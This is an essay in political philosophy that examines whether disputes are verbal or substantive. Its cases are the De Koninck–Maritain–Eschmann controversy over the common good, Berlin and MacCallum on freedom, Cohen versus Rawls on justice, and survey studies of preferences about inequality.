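McInerny finds Maritain's distinction between individual and person puzzling, because Thomists define a person as an individual with a rational nature, which makes a person one kind of individual. He also notices that Maritain uses the distinction in two ways. Sometimes "individual" describes a moral failing, that of someone grasping and ruled by his appetites, who could become more of a person by living better. At other times it describes a fixed fact about everybody, which Maritain uses to explain why we owe the city our service. The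 two uses are hard to reconcile, since it would be odd if only our selfish side had a duty to die for the city.

### De Koninck's book

Charles De Koninck, dean of philosophy at Laval University in Quebec, published *On the Primacy of the Common Good: Against the Personalists* in French in 1943 (English translation 1997). Personalists put the dignity of the person at the centre of politics, and many readers took this to be the obvious reply to totalitarianism. De Koninck opposed totalitarianism too, and his foreword begins "Human society is made for man." He and Maritain agreed that society is for people, but they gave different accounts of what is good for people.

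De Koninck starts from the idea that a thing's good is whatever it desires insofar as it desires its own perfection. A thing's own good need not be private. An animal eats to keep itself alive, but it also raises and defends its young, and De Koninck thinks the good of its species is a greater good *for that animal* than its own food. Creatures that can think can desire goods that extend further, up to the good of the whole universe and finally God.

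For De Koninck, a common good is a good that one person can have while others have it too. He says that the good of a family is better for each member than a private good precisely because it is also good for the others. He denies that the common good is the total of everybody's private goods, which would be only a collection. He also denies that it is the good of the group considered as one large individual, since that would be an "alien good" to the members, who might have to sacrifice themselves to it. He says that collectivists and personalists both make this second mistake. Personalists take "common good" to mean the good of something other than the person, and so they defend the person against it.

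De Koninck compared his opponents to the fallen angels, who in his telling refused a higher happiness because they would have had to share it. The language was strong, but the book named almost none of these opponents. Petagine (2023), in *The Common Good and its Primacy*, notes that De Koninck openly criticised two American writers on democracy, Mortimer Adler and Walter Farrell. But he didn't mention Maritain, whom most readers thought of first.

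### Two friends of Maritain

Yves Simon, a philosopher at Notre Dame and a follower of Maritain, reviewed the book in 1944. *In Defence of Saint Thomas* (De Koninck 1945) quotes the review at length. Simon called De Koninck's theory "a very sound foundation" for further work on the common good, and the views De Koninck condemned "vicious stupidities". But he objected to the subtitle. He wrote that Maritain would find those views just as odious, and that a book that let readers attribute them to Maritain had much the same effect as "plain calumny".

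Ignatius Eschmann, a Dominican priest who taught in Toronto and was also a friend of Maritain, read the same book and came to the opposite conclusion. He wrote *In Defense of Jacques Maritain* (1945) after Jules Baisnée had used De Koninck's arguments against Maritain by name. Eschmann says that De Koninck was plainly attacking Maritain's doctrine, that the doctrine is true, and that De Koninck's own thesis is "manifest error".

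Eschmann's main objection is to De Koninck's claim that people seek God as a common good. Thomists hold that seeing God after death is the highest human happiness. Eschmann argues that people seek God as he is in himself, the perfect good, and that his role as the source of good in everything else is secondary. The distinction is like that between admiring a teacher for her learning and admiring her for what her pupils got from it. Eschmann thinks "common good" properly describes only God's effects on others. He cites Aquinas's remark that a single soul enjoying God would be happy even if it had no neighbour to love.

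The good of a political community ranks lower still. Eschmann calls it the highest *useful* good, "but nothing more". If the pope tells a monk to leave his prayers and run a diocese, the monk should obey because the needs of the diocese are more urgent, though not more valuable, than what he gives up.

Eschmann also accuses De Koninck of mixing up "two entirely different problems" in Aquinas. One is whether a loving God governs the universe, and the other is what rank thinking creatures have within it. He says De Koninck used passages about God's government to settle the question of rank.

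In his reply, which was longer than his book, De Koninck complained that Eschmann ignored his account of the common good and argued instead from the totalitarian notion that De Koninck had rejected. He also traced how Eschmann changed one of his phrases. De Koninck had written that persons "materially constitute" the order of the universe, meaning that they are among the things that make it up. Eschmann paraphrased this by calling persons "material parts", then replaced "order of the universe" with "cosmos", and concluded that on De Koninck's view people have no more choice than the pistons in a steam engine.

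De Koninck points out that Simon and Eschmann both knew Maritain's work well and that each was certain about whether Maritain held the condemned views. He adds that Maritain was alive and could presumably speak for himself.

### Maritain's answer

Four chapters of Maritain's answer appeared in 1946, in John FitzGerald's English translation. In a footnote, Maritain thanks Eschmann for defending him, then says that the critic had attacked "ideas which are not mine". He hopes his paper will end the misunderstandings by correcting some excessive expressions that he himself did not use. McInerny calls this "extremely Delphic", since the excessive expressions were presumably Eschmann's. In the introduction to *The Person and the Common Good*, Maritain says that at least a dozen doctrines are called personalism, and that some of them share only the word "person". He also complains in the book about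 polemicists who "fabricate monsters" and attribute them to anonymous adversaries.

Maritain himself holds that each person is directed straight to God, and that this ranks above every *created* common good, including the good of political society and the order of the universe. The word "created" leaves room for an uncreated common good. In another footnote Maritain calls God "the separated common good of the universe", which is close to what De Koninck had said and Eschmann had denied.

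Maritain makes a second concession in the same footnote. Leaving aside God's grace, he says, God loves a thinking creature for the sake of the order of the universe before he loves it for itself. A created person is more a part than a person, which Maritain says Kant failed to see. With grace, however, God wills each person for that person's own sake before he wills the perfection of this world.

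### Were they answering the same question?

Several people at the time thought that the whole affair was a misunderstanding. In December 1945 Simon wrote to Maritain about a talk he had had in Quebec with another Thomist, Jacques de Monléon. McInerny reports the letter, in which Simon lists five propositions and says that he, Maritain, De Koninck and de Monléon agree on them completely:

1. A good that belongs to a higher order always outranks one that belongs to a lower order.
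2. Within a given order, the common good always comes before any private good.
3. In God, who is an absolute person, common good and personal good coincide completely.
4. The more a created person is a person, the more that person's good tends to coincide with the common good.
5. Nothing limits the primacy of the common good within its order. Where the primacy disappears, as in 3 and 4, no private good has taken its place. There is simply no longer a question of which comes first.

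Simon's letter is good evidence that a friend of both men could see no doctrinal disagreement between them, but weaker evidence that De Koninck would have accepted everything in it. Proposition 4 assumes that someone can be a person to a greater or lesser degree. This fits Maritain's distinction between individual and person, which De Koninck did not use.

People could also accept the list while disagreeing about the word "order", by which Simon means a level of goods, such as political life or the soul's life with God. Eschmann accepted that common goods come first within their own orders. But he thought the highest good was personal, the soul's own vision of God, so he could have agreed to propositions 1 and 2 and still rejected De Koninck's book. His view seems to conflict with proposition 5, and Simon did not count him among those who agreed.

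Luquet (2014), in *Charles De Koninck et le bien commun*, quotes a May 1946 letter from Maritain to his friend Charles Journet. Maritain writes that De Koninck "shifts the question" by comparing the person with the common good of the entire universe, when the issue was the common good of society. If Maritain was right, he and De Koninck were arguing about different questions.

The accusation is partly fair. Armour (1987), in *Charles De Koninck, the Common Good, and the Human Environment*, agrees that De Koninck's deepest concern was how human beings relate to the rest of creation, and thinks the dispute rested partly on a misconception about this. Armour argues that if the universe has a good of its own, to which variety contributes, then we may not wipe out the whales just because it would suit us. But De Koninck also wrote about families, cities and nations. He held that the good of a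 society depends on the good of the universe, so he could reasonably have denied that he had shifted from one question to the other.

Luquet tells the story to show that the dispute was about ideas, not personalities. He quotes a 1942 letter in which De Koninck calls personalism a very false conception of the foundations of society. Roy (2006), in *Charles De Koninck at the Crossroads of Catholic Moral Thought*, adds that De Koninck's letters support the suspicion that he had Maritain in mind, and that deep philosophical differences lay behind his refusal to sign Maritain's 1942 manifesto against totalitarianism. De Koninck may have sincerely opposed personalism and still misdescribed it, since Roy also writes that no personalist ever recognised himself in the views De Koninck condemned.

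Luquet's conclusion supports Maritain's diagnosis more than he intends. He says the personalists never understood De Koninck's question. They thought he was asking whether a person is worth more than a society, but he was asking whether the good of society is a greater good *for the person* than the person is for himself. These questions are easy to confuse, but we can answer them independently. Someone may think that one child is worth more than any orchestra, and also that playing in an orchestra is better for the child than always playing alone.

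### What "common good" meant

Aquinas used the Latin phrase *bonum commune* so broadly that its senses were easy to confuse. Velez Saenz (1951) explains in *The Doctrine of the Common Good of Civil Society* that it usually covers any good that several beings share or towards which different beings are directed. Eschmann himself calls the notion "very elusive", and notes that Aquinas once called happiness a common good because everyone can attain it. Happiness in that sense is common the way good eyesight is, since each person has his own, whereas the citizens of a city all enjoy the same peace.

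Petagine's list of later literature includes G. Froelich's 1989 article *The Equivocal Status of Bonum commune* ("equivocal" means having more than one sense). He also reports that in 1959 the Thomist Louis Lachance accused De Koninck of confusing *bonum commune* with *bonum in communi*, roughly the common good with good in general.

We can apply the subscript test, with one numbered term for each man's meaning. Roughly:

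- *common good1* (De Koninck): a good that many can have as their own, whether or not more than one of them actually has it;
- *common good2* (Eschmann): a good that does good to a number of people who share in it;
- *common good3* (Maritain, when he writes about politics): the good of a society of persons, which must flow back to them as persons.

De Koninck asserts "The common good is the highest good" of common good1, because he thinks that God is the good most able to be shared. Eschmann denies it of common good2, and Maritain denies it of common good3. All three claims are compatible. Eschmann doesn't deny that many souls can enjoy God, and De Koninck doesn't think that politics is the highest thing in life. Much of the quarrel over the "primacy of the common good" was therefore verbal.

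Some of it was not. The table gives sentences that avoid the phrase, with the answers that each man's writings support.

| Sentence | De Koninck | Eschmann | Maritain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens should sometimes give up private advantages for their city. | yes | yes | yes |
| Union with God is better for a person than anything a city can offer. | yes | yes | yes |
| The peace and justice of a city are good in themselves, as well as useful to its citizens. | yes | no | yes |
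| Grace aside, God puts the order of the universe before the good of any one creature. | yes | unclear | yes |
| To love God properly, we must love him as a good that others can share. | yes | no | unclear |
| A person, considered as a person, is part of a larger whole. | yes | no | no |

Maritain's answer about the city comes from a footnote on animal societies. He says their parts benefit only so that the whole can survive, but the common good of a human society has to reach its members as persons. He classes that good as a *bonum honestum*, a good worth wanting for its own sake. Eschmann's answer on the order of the universe is unclear because he compares the universe with a soul destined to see God. For Maritain this belongs to the order of grace, where he too puts the person first.

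### De Koninck and Eschmann

The dispute between De Koninck and Eschmann was partly verbal. Their argument about pistons depended on what "material" meant, and Eschmann mostly wrote as if De Koninck meant a collective that absorbs its members. McInerny thinks it fair to say that De Koninck "demolished" Eschmann, and Luquet also sides with De Koninck, but both translated some of De Koninck's work and are unlikely to be neutral.

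But two real disagreements remain. One concerns the single soul enjoying God. De Koninck agrees with Eschmann that it would be happy. He adds that it would still have to love God as a good too great for one soul, which others *could* share, and that anyone who ignored this would really be loving himself. Eschmann thinks the soul's happiness is complete without any thought of others. No definition of "common good" settles this, because we can ask, without using the phrase, whether the soul's love would be defective.

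The other disagreement directly concerns the ends of society. If Eschmann is right, a peaceful and just city is an excellent tool, and a citizen who got everything he needed without it would have lost nothing. De Koninck thinks this citizen would have lost part of his own good. Two members of a town council could disagree in this way and still support the same budget.

### Eschmann and Maritain

Eschmann believed that he was defending Maritain's position, and Maritain thanked him for it. Yet Maritain called God a common good without Eschmann's reservations, and treated the good of political society as more than useful. On both points he was closer to De Koninck, whom Eschmann was attacking. Eschmann and Maritain did agree that a person, as such, is not a part of society. Eschmann says there is "not the slightest doubt" that Maritain is right about this, though he admits that he took a long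 time to understand Maritain's theory. Otherwise, their agreement looks verbal, with a shared cause and vocabulary hiding real differences.

### Simon and the others

Simon and De Koninck had no significant doctrinal dispute. They disagreed about whether De Koninck's book would lead readers to blame Maritain, and it soon did. Simon and Eschmann disagreed about whether De Koninck's theory was true and whether Maritain rejected it. Maritain was alive to answer the second question, and his footnotes mostly support Simon.

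### De Koninck and Maritain

The dispute between Maritain and De Koninck over the common good itself was largely a misunderstanding. Petagine finds "substantial agreement" between them by 1947. McInerny explains that the agreement was hard to see because of how Maritain put his view. When he wrote that the person rises above the common good of society, readers could think he meant that a person's private good comes first. He meant that people are made for a higher good, which is also common.

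Petagine names two theses that still divided them. Maritain kept the distinction between individual and person, and the view that the person is a whole who transcends being part of anything. Petagine calls the clash over whether the person is a part "direct".

Some of that clash also depends on what "part" means. A hand is part of a body, and people will risk a hand to save the body. A violinist is part of an orchestra, but she has her own life and plays partly because she loves the music. Maritain denies that persons are parts in the way hands are, and De Koninck could agree, since he says the common good is each person's own good. De Koninck holds that people find their good by taking their place in a larger order, as a violinist does. Maritain could accept much of that, given what he concedes about the order of the universe.

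They also had an ordinary disagreement about how far one of Aquinas's claims extends. Maritain's side relied on Aquinas's remark that being a part is contrary to being a person. De Koninck pointed out that Aquinas was discussing the soul after death, which is not a person because it is only part of a human being. Maritain replied in a footnote that the principle is general and applies, in a different way, to societies made up of persons.

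The clearest remaining difference concerns dignity, and we can state it without the words "part", "individual" or "common good". De Koninck holds that people have dignity because of the end they are made for, and that they can lose it by turning away from that end. Petagine reports that De Koninck quotes Aquinas's harsh statement that someone who sins falls from human dignity. Maritain bases his case on what a person is, a spiritual being who knows and chooses. This suggests that a criminal keeps his dignity whatever he has done, so the disagreement bears on how to treat criminals.

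## Freedom, justice and equality as ends of society

Politicians argue about whether a particular tax makes people freer or a particular gap in wealth is unjust, but few need to argue that freedom, justice or equality is good. Nearly everybody uses the three words as praise, so people have a reason to stretch their meanings. This can make it hard to tell whether two people who disagree about a tax would still disagree if they used the words in the same way.

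### Berlin's two questions

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) writes in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that historians have recorded more than two hundred senses of "freedom", and he examines two of them. The question of negative liberty is how much people can do without interference from others, and the question of positive liberty is who or what controls their actions. Berlin calls the questions "clearly different", although their answers may overlap.

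He gives the example of a liberal-minded despot who lets his subjects do largely as they like. They have a lot of negative liberty, but they do not govern themselves. An elected government, by contrast, can regulate its citizens' lives in detail. So two people who argue over whether the despot's subjects are free could both be right, like Ines and Tom on why cities exist.

Berlin thinks the argument is about something real, because the wish to govern oneself and the wish to be left alone are different desires. He says their divergence led to "the great clash of ideologies" of his time. He also traces how positive liberty could turn into its opposite. Positive liberty begins as the harmless wish to be one's own master. But people can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people, so philosophers divided each person into a rational self that should rule and an impulsive self that should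 obey. Some then identified the rational self with something larger, such as a class, a nation or a state. A ruler who accepts this can coerce people and claim that their real selves chose what they are forced to do.

Berlin accepts that it may sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good, but he rejects the claim that they have not been forced because they would have agreed if they had been wiser. He also says that giving up freedom for equality may be right, but that the person who does so still loses some freedom, and that it is confused to say he has gained a "social" or "economic" kind instead.

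### MacCallum's formula

Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argues that there is only one concept of freedom. Whenever we talk about the freedom of people, he says, we mean that *x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*, where *x* is an agent, *y* is an obstacle and *z* is an action or condition. We often leave out a part that the context supplies. "Free beer" is beer that people are free from the usual rules of the market to drink without paying. When President Roosevelt spoke of freedom from hunger, he wanted a world in which economic and political conditions didn't prevent people from getting food when they tried to, not one in which dieters and hunger strikers were made to eat.

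If every case of freedom has all three parts, "freedom from" and "freedom to" can't be two kinds of freedom. MacCallum thinks the two camps share the concept and disagree about what belongs in each place:

- For *x*, writers in the negative camp count ordinary human beings. Some in the positive camp count the rational self inside a person, or a community to which the person belongs.
- For *y*, the negative camp usually counts only obstacles that other people's arrangements create. Its opponents may count any obstacle that people could remove, whoever or whatever caused it.
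- For *z*, the negative camp tends to mention actions, such as raising a family, and the positive camp tends to mention conditions of character.

MacCallum thinks that calling these differences two concepts of freedom would be like saying that "to the left of" changes its meaning when we switch from talking about an apple and an orange to talking about their seeds. He also doubts that the camps are coherent. Berlin's negative camp includes Locke, who wrote that a law which hedges us in "only from bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. And if a man is in chains, it makes little difference whether we say he is unfree because of the chains or because he has no key.

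"Two Concepts of Liberty" is closer to MacCallum's view than its title suggests, since Berlin too says that ideas of freedom come directly from ideas of what a self is. MacCallum admits that we could describe some of the differences as differences over what "freedom" means, but he sees no decisive reason to do so and thinks it would draw attention away from the questions about persons and obstacles. So the dispute over whether there is one concept of freedom or two is partly about how to describe something on which both men agree.

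### A tax that pays for schools

Suppose a government raises income tax to pay for free schools. Marta says this makes people less free, and Owen says it makes them freer. They can use MacCallum's formula to say what they mean.

| Claim | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax makes people less free. | taxpayers | the law that makes them pay | spend that part of their income as they like |
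| The tax makes people freer. | children of poor parents | fees that their parents can't afford | train as nurses or engineers |
| Schooling makes people freer. | adults who went to school | ignorance and impulse | live as they would choose on reflection |
| Compulsory schooling makes people less free. | children | the law against truancy | spend the day elsewhere |

All four claims could be true. Marta is thinking of the taxpayers and Owen is thinking of the children, so they don't contradict each other unless one of them adds a claim about people in general. "The tax makes people freer" is too unclear to be worth arguing about, and if they keep arguing about it, they will be arguing about different things.

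Marta and Owen may still disagree about whether a child who lacks an education faces an obstacle. Marta may say that nobody is stopping the child from becoming a nurse, and that the child is only unable to, as a blind man is unable to read. Berlin thinks the answer depends on a theory about causes, because a poor man is unfree to buy bread only if other people have made arrangements that keep him poor. If Marta and Owen disagree about whether fees, wages and inheritance laws produced the child's situation, their dispute is factual, and an economic historian could help with it.

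Suppose they agree about all the causes, but Marta still refuses to call the child unfree because nobody meant to keep the child out of nursing. If she just prefers to use "unfree" that way, the rest of the argument is verbal. But she may think that a government has a stronger duty to remove obstacles that people deliberately create than to help with other misfortunes. Owen may think it matters only whether an obstacle can be removed and what that would cost, which is the reasoning MacCallum attributes to the positive camp. They can argue about that without using the word "free".

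The formula doesn't settle how they should weigh one person's freedom against another's. Even if Marta accepts that the tax takes some freedom from one group and gives some to another, she can deny that the state may make the exchange. MacCallum warns that people easily confuse whether something interferes with us and whether it does so legitimately. Owen would make this mistake if he said the tax isn't a restriction because the taxpayers voted for the government. Marta would make it if she thought proving the tax a restriction was enough to prove it wrong.

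### Freedom as an achievement

Berlin replied to MacCallum that a man struggling against his chains need not have any further aim: "He just wants to remove the yoke". The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* quotes this passage and treats the man as a counterexample to MacCallum's formula. But the formula doesn't require him to have plans. Once the chains are off, he is free to walk about, whether or not he has thought about where to go.

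The historian Quentin Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, also finds Berlin's reply confused, and offers a better one. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green described freedom as the state in which a man has "realised his ideal of himself". Skinner points out that Green is describing someone who has *succeeded* in becoming something, not someone who is free to become it. The same goes for Hannah Arendt's view that people are free when they take part in politics, and for Thomas Cranmer's statement that the service of God "is perfect freedom". There will be as many freedoms of this kind as there are views about the essence of human nature. Skinner doesn't endorse any of them, and claims only that they make sense and don't fit MacCallum's formula.

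A defender of MacCallum could reply that his formula fits Skinner's own explanation of why Green was talking about freedom rather than goodness or happiness. Skinner says that only the most fulfilling way of life overcomes the obstacles to realising our full potential, which gives us an agent, some obstacles and something to become. But Skinner is right that the formula leaves out the difference between having an opportunity and having used it. If a woman goes to a free school and then does nothing with what she learned, most people in Berlin's negative camp would say that she was free all along, while Green would say that she has not yet become free.

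But we can also mark that difference with subscripts. She is free1, since nothing stops her from living as well as she could, but she isn't free2, since she doesn't live that way. Marta, Owen and Green could all agree on this. They would then have to decide whether the state should only make it possible for people to live well or also push them to do so. Clara and Hugo disagreed about the same question when they argued over fining a man who wastes his talents, and they never mentioned freedom.

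### Cohen's charge against Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow inequalities in income and wealth only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefited the worst-off as much as possible. He calls this last condition the difference principle.

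The philosopher G. A. Cohen objects in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that principles chosen behind Rawls's veil of ignorance aren't principles of justice. He calls them rules of regulation, which we adopt to run our affairs in light of the facts and everything we care about. The people behind the veil consider how an economy works, whether others will follow the rules, and whether anyone can check that they do. These are good things to consider when making rules, but Cohen thinks they have no bearing on what justice is.

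A town might tax houses in a few broad bands because valuing every house exactly would cost too much. Two neighbours whose houses are worth almost the same could then fall in different bands and pay different amounts. The bands may be the best rule available and still be slightly unjust to one of the neighbours. If "just" meant "in accordance with the best rule", we couldn't call the best rule unjust.

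Cohen argues more generally that our most basic principles don't depend on any facts. Suppose someone says that we should keep promises because people can't carry out their projects if others break their word. This fact supports the principle only if we already think that we should help people to carry out their projects. That further principle may rest on another fact, but then a still more basic principle must explain why that fact supports it. Cohen concludes that Rawls's principles can't be basic, because they depend on facts about psychology and economics.

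### Different questions or a real disagreement?

There is a good case that Cohen and Rawls answer different questions, because a person could agree with Cohen that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and also think that Rawls's principles are the best rules for a modern country. Cohen himself accepts that it can make sense to pay talented people more if they will not otherwise do work that helps the poor. He denies only that the result is fully just. If "just1" means just by Cohen's standard and "just2" means in line with the rules people would choose behind the veil, a tax system could be just2 without being just1, and both men might vote for it.

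The case on the other side starts from Rawls's own aims. He calls justice the "first virtue of social institutions" and uses the veil of ignorance to find out what it requires of them. He didn't believe that his principles only approximated some prior pattern of fair shares, so he would have rejected the offer to keep his rules and let Cohen have the word "justice". He thought that the poorest members of a society that followed his principles would have nothing to complain of, whereas Cohen thought that some of them would still have a complaint, even if it was better not to act on it. We can state their disagreement without the word "justice" by asking whether the arrangement leaves anything to regret.

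Their dispute over incentives goes further. A surgeon might agree to see more patients only if the hospital doubles her pay, and the poorest patients might gain from this. The difference principle seems to permit the higher pay, since the poor would be worse off without it. Cohen replies that they would be worse off only because the surgeon is unwilling to do the extra work for her present salary, though she could. If she believes that inequalities must help the poor, she can hardly cite her own unwillingness as the reason this one is necessary. Cohen compares her to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument is sound, but the kidnapper can't decently use it, because he makes its second premise true.

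A follower of Rawls can answer that his principles apply to the "basic structure" of society, such as its constitution, markets and tax laws. Once those satisfy the principles, people may look for the best pay they can get. Cohen thinks that the same standard should guide people's everyday choices, though he allows them some room to favour themselves. So we can drop the word "justice" and ask whether the surgeon wrongs the poor by holding out for more money. Cohen thinks that she does beyond some point, while a Rawlsian thinks that she doesn't as long as she pays her taxes. No definition of "justice" would resolve this disagreement, which affects how a surgeon should live, if not how much tax she should pay.

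Cohen's charge that Rawls had changed the question therefore explains only part of their disagreement. A Rawlsian could answer that charge by renaming his principles, but he and Cohen would still disagree about the surgeon.

### How much inequality people want

The word "equality" causes trouble even for researchers who only want to measure what others think of it. *Building a Better America* (Norton and Ariely, 2011) reports a 2005 survey of 5,522 Americans, whose incomes and votes roughly matched the country's. All respondents first read a definition of wealth as what people own minus what they owe.

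The survey showed respondents pie charts of how three unnamed countries divide wealth among the richest fifth of the population, the next fifth, and so on. One chart was perfectly equal, one showed the United States, and one was based on Sweden. Respondents had to say which country they would rather join if they might end up anywhere in its distribution of wealth, an idea that Norton and Ariely borrowed from Rawls. Between the American and Swedish charts, 92% chose the Swedish one, including 90.2% of people who had voted for George W. Bush. Respondents also slightly preferred the Swedish chart to perfect equality.

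Respondents then estimated the actual distribution of wealth in America and described their ideal one. On average, they guessed that the richest fifth owned about 59% of the wealth and thought that 32% would be ideal. The true figure was about 84%. Every group wanted some inequality, but less than it thought existed. Women, poorer people and Democratic voters wanted somewhat more equality than others did.

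The label "Sweden" was misleading. Norton and Ariely drew the chart from Sweden's distribution of *income*, which is much more equal than its distribution of wealth. They explain in a footnote that they did this to get a clear contrast. The headline finding therefore doesn't show that Americans would prefer wealth to be distributed as it is in Sweden.

### Replications and objections

The numbers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Kimmo Eriksson and Brent Simpson repeated the survey's question about percentages in 2012 and got nearly the same answers. According to Norton and Ariely's reply, *American's desire for less wealth inequality* (2013), the original respondents put the ratio of the poorest fifth's wealth to the richest fifth's at 1 to 19.8, and the new ones at 1 to 21.2. But when Eriksson and Simpson asked instead for the average wealth of people in each fifth, the ratio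 was 1 to 1,500. The two questions should give the same ratio, because each fifth contains the same number of people.

The true ratio is about 1 to 1,000. In their reply, Norton and Ariely concede that the question about averages gives answers closer to the truth, but defend their conclusion that Americans want less inequality. Eriksson and Simpson replied in *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used* (2013) that the original conclusions are "artifacts of an invalid measure". The instructions probably contributed to the problem. Norton and Ariely told respondents to give each fifth 20% if they favoured perfect equality, and people may have started from that figure and not moved far enough from it. This could have lowered both the ideal of 32% and the guess of 59%.

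It seems clearer that people want less inequality than how much less they want. In a conference poster, Pennycook (2015) reports that only 3 of 120 participants thought the richest fifth ought to have a larger share than they believed it had. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to leave little doubt. The poster also summarises a 2014 study by Chambers, Swan and Heesacker in which people *over*estimated income inequality, so the question of whether Americans underestimate "inequality" needs to specify income or wealth.

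### Equality and fairness

In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom argue that people are bothered by economic unfairness, which often comes with economic inequality, and that there is no evidence that inequality itself bothers them. They review laboratory studies, comparisons between cultures and experiments with babies and young children. They say that people asked about the ideal distribution of wealth in their country "actually prefer unequal societies".

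In Evonomics' *People Don't Actually Want Equality*, Bloom describes an experiment by Shaw and Olson in which children had to divide five erasers between two boys, Dan and Mark, who had done the same amount of work. Most children wanted to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. When the researchers said that Dan had done more work, the children happily gave him three and Mark two.

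The two papers agree on what people prefer, although their titles seem to conflict. Norton and Ariely say that Americans want more equality, while the 2017 paper says that people prefer inequality. Both descriptions fit someone who thinks that the richest fifth should own 32% of the wealth, which is less than the 59% that people thought it owned but more than the 20% it would own under perfect equality. "Unequal" in the 2017 title means "not perfectly equal", and Norton and Ariely had already reported that every group wanted some inequality.

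People who prefer a more equal distribution could disagree about the reasons. Norton and Ariely's pie charts don't show whether the rich earned their money, inherited it or stole it, so participants' answers can't show whether they object to the gap itself. An experiment by Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli comes closer to testing this. Participants chose between hypothetical distributions of income among seven or more people. They favoured distributions that gave the poorest person more, and also ones that gave the richest person less. This suggests that a very high income can bother people in its own right, but participants may have assumed that anyone so rich had come by the money unfairly.

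Sznycer et al. (2017) found that motives such as compassion and envy predicted who supported redistribution, but a taste for fairness did not. This doesn't contradict Starmans and colleagues, who claimed that people generally mind unfairness, not that fair-minded people favour redistribution. If nearly everyone minds unfairness, fairness can't explain why some people support a tax and others oppose it. *Attitudes to inequality* (2022) offers a better explanation, that people judge inequalities by their source but disagree about what the source is. For example, two people may both think that hard work deserves more money but disagree about whether a particular millionaire worked hard.

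People differ about what is fair. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most respondents took positions between strict equality and the libertarian view, and that paying people according to their answers made no significant difference to the results. This supports Starmans and colleagues' view that few people want everyone to have the same amount.

### Two words for one idea

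The political philosopher Chris Bertram (2017) objected in *The poverty of psychology* that the paper took "equality" to mean equal amounts of money, which no political philosopher regards as fundamentally important. Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether people should be equal in resources, welfare, opportunity or social status. Luck egalitarians, such as Cohen, think that people should be equal in the circumstances they didn't choose, and that inequalities resulting from their free choices are acceptable. Cohen would pay people extra for unpleasant work, so his kind of equality sometimes requires unequal pay. Bertram adds that what the psychologists call "fairness" is the sensible version of equality.

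If Bertram is right, he and the psychologists have little to disagree about. Without using the words "equality" or "fairness", both sides could agree that a boy who does more work should get more erasers, and that it is bad if one child has fewer chances than another because of who her parents are. One of Bertram's readers suggested that people outside philosophy usually mean money when they talk about equality. If so, the psychologists used the word in its ordinary sense. The remaining question is how journalists and voters use the word, which a survey could answer.

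A smaller verbal dispute broke out in the comments below Bertram's post. A reader who works in public health couldn't see how a philosopher could deny that inequalities in money matter "fundamentally", when they make people ill. Another philosopher, Harry, explained that she was talking about causes, while Bertram was talking about what matters morally for its own sake. Harry thought she would also accept the philosophers' claim, since what she minded was presumably the illness, and concluded that they had no disagreement, "just different usage". She replied that she saw roughly what he meant but wasn't quite sure, because having money also changes how people experience themselves and the world, a claim his distinction doesn't settle.

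### Essentially contested concepts

Some philosophers think that disputes over words such as "freedom" and "justice" are not merely verbal, even when nobody can agree on a definition. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced the term "essentially contested concept" in 1956 and gave social justice, democracy and art as examples. Such a concept applies to a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different ways. New circumstances can change which ranking seems best. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word and defends that use against theirs.

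This would also be true of two groups who had given one word two meanings. So Gallie adds that all sides must trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept, and that their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop the original achievement. He imagines a sport in which teams play continually and nobody counts points. Spectators call the team that plays best "the champions", and they are all talking about the same game, though one group of fans cares most about speed and another about strategy or style.

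Suppose the fans stop using the word "champions". They can agree that one team is the fastest and another the cleverest, and they may find nothing else to disagree about. But if there is only one trophy, they still have to decide who gets it. And if young players copy whichever team the fans admire most, the fans may care a good deal whether the young learn speed or strategy. The dispute continues because the fans have to make a choice together, and the shared original example does little to help them make it.

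Many political disputes lack a shared example that both sides accept. Marxists have one in the writings of Marx, and Alistair Grimes (1982) discusses their quarrels in *Ideological Disputes*. Some Marxists called the Soviet Union a socialist state and others called it "state capitalist", and both sides quoted the same books. In Grimes's view, no description of what had happened in Russia since 1917 would have changed their minds, because each side's terms had already decided the matter. The two sides clearly had a subject in common, but any given argument between them could still have been only about the label. To find out, we would need to ask whether they also disagreed about something like who should run a factory.

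### One concept, rival conceptions

Rawls makes a simpler argument by distinguishing the *concept* of justice, which people share, from their various *conceptions* of it. People with rival conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between their competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Similarly, MacCallum's formula could express the concept of freedom, and different values of *x*, *y* and *z* could express rival conceptions of it.

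Sudarshan (2023), in *Reasonable Disagreement and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, describes two people, Barry and Nora, who both appeal to justice but disagree about abortion. Barry, who grew up among poor single mothers, gives more weight to women's control of their bodies. Nora, who grew up among poor women under pressure to have abortions, gives more weight to the life of the foetus. Sudarshan uses the case to illustrate theories on which people share a concept but weigh the considerations that belong to it differently. He thinks these theories have trouble when people's whole outlooks conflict, and that supposing moral and political words express a special type of concept can't solve the problem.

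Barry and Nora plainly disagree, and we can see this without appealing to a shared concept. If we leave out the word "justice" and ask whether the law should permit abortion in the first three months, Barry says yes and Nora says no. They would still disagree if one of them had learned to use "justice" for something else.

People can also share a concept without really disagreeing. Marta and Owen could both accept MacCallum's formula and still argue at cross-purposes, because one was thinking of taxpayers and the other of children. Bertram and the psychologists could both accept that equality means treating people as equals, with one side thinking of money and the other of opportunity. On Rawls's distinction they have rival conceptions of one concept, yet nearly all of their disagreement disappears once they stop using the word "equality".

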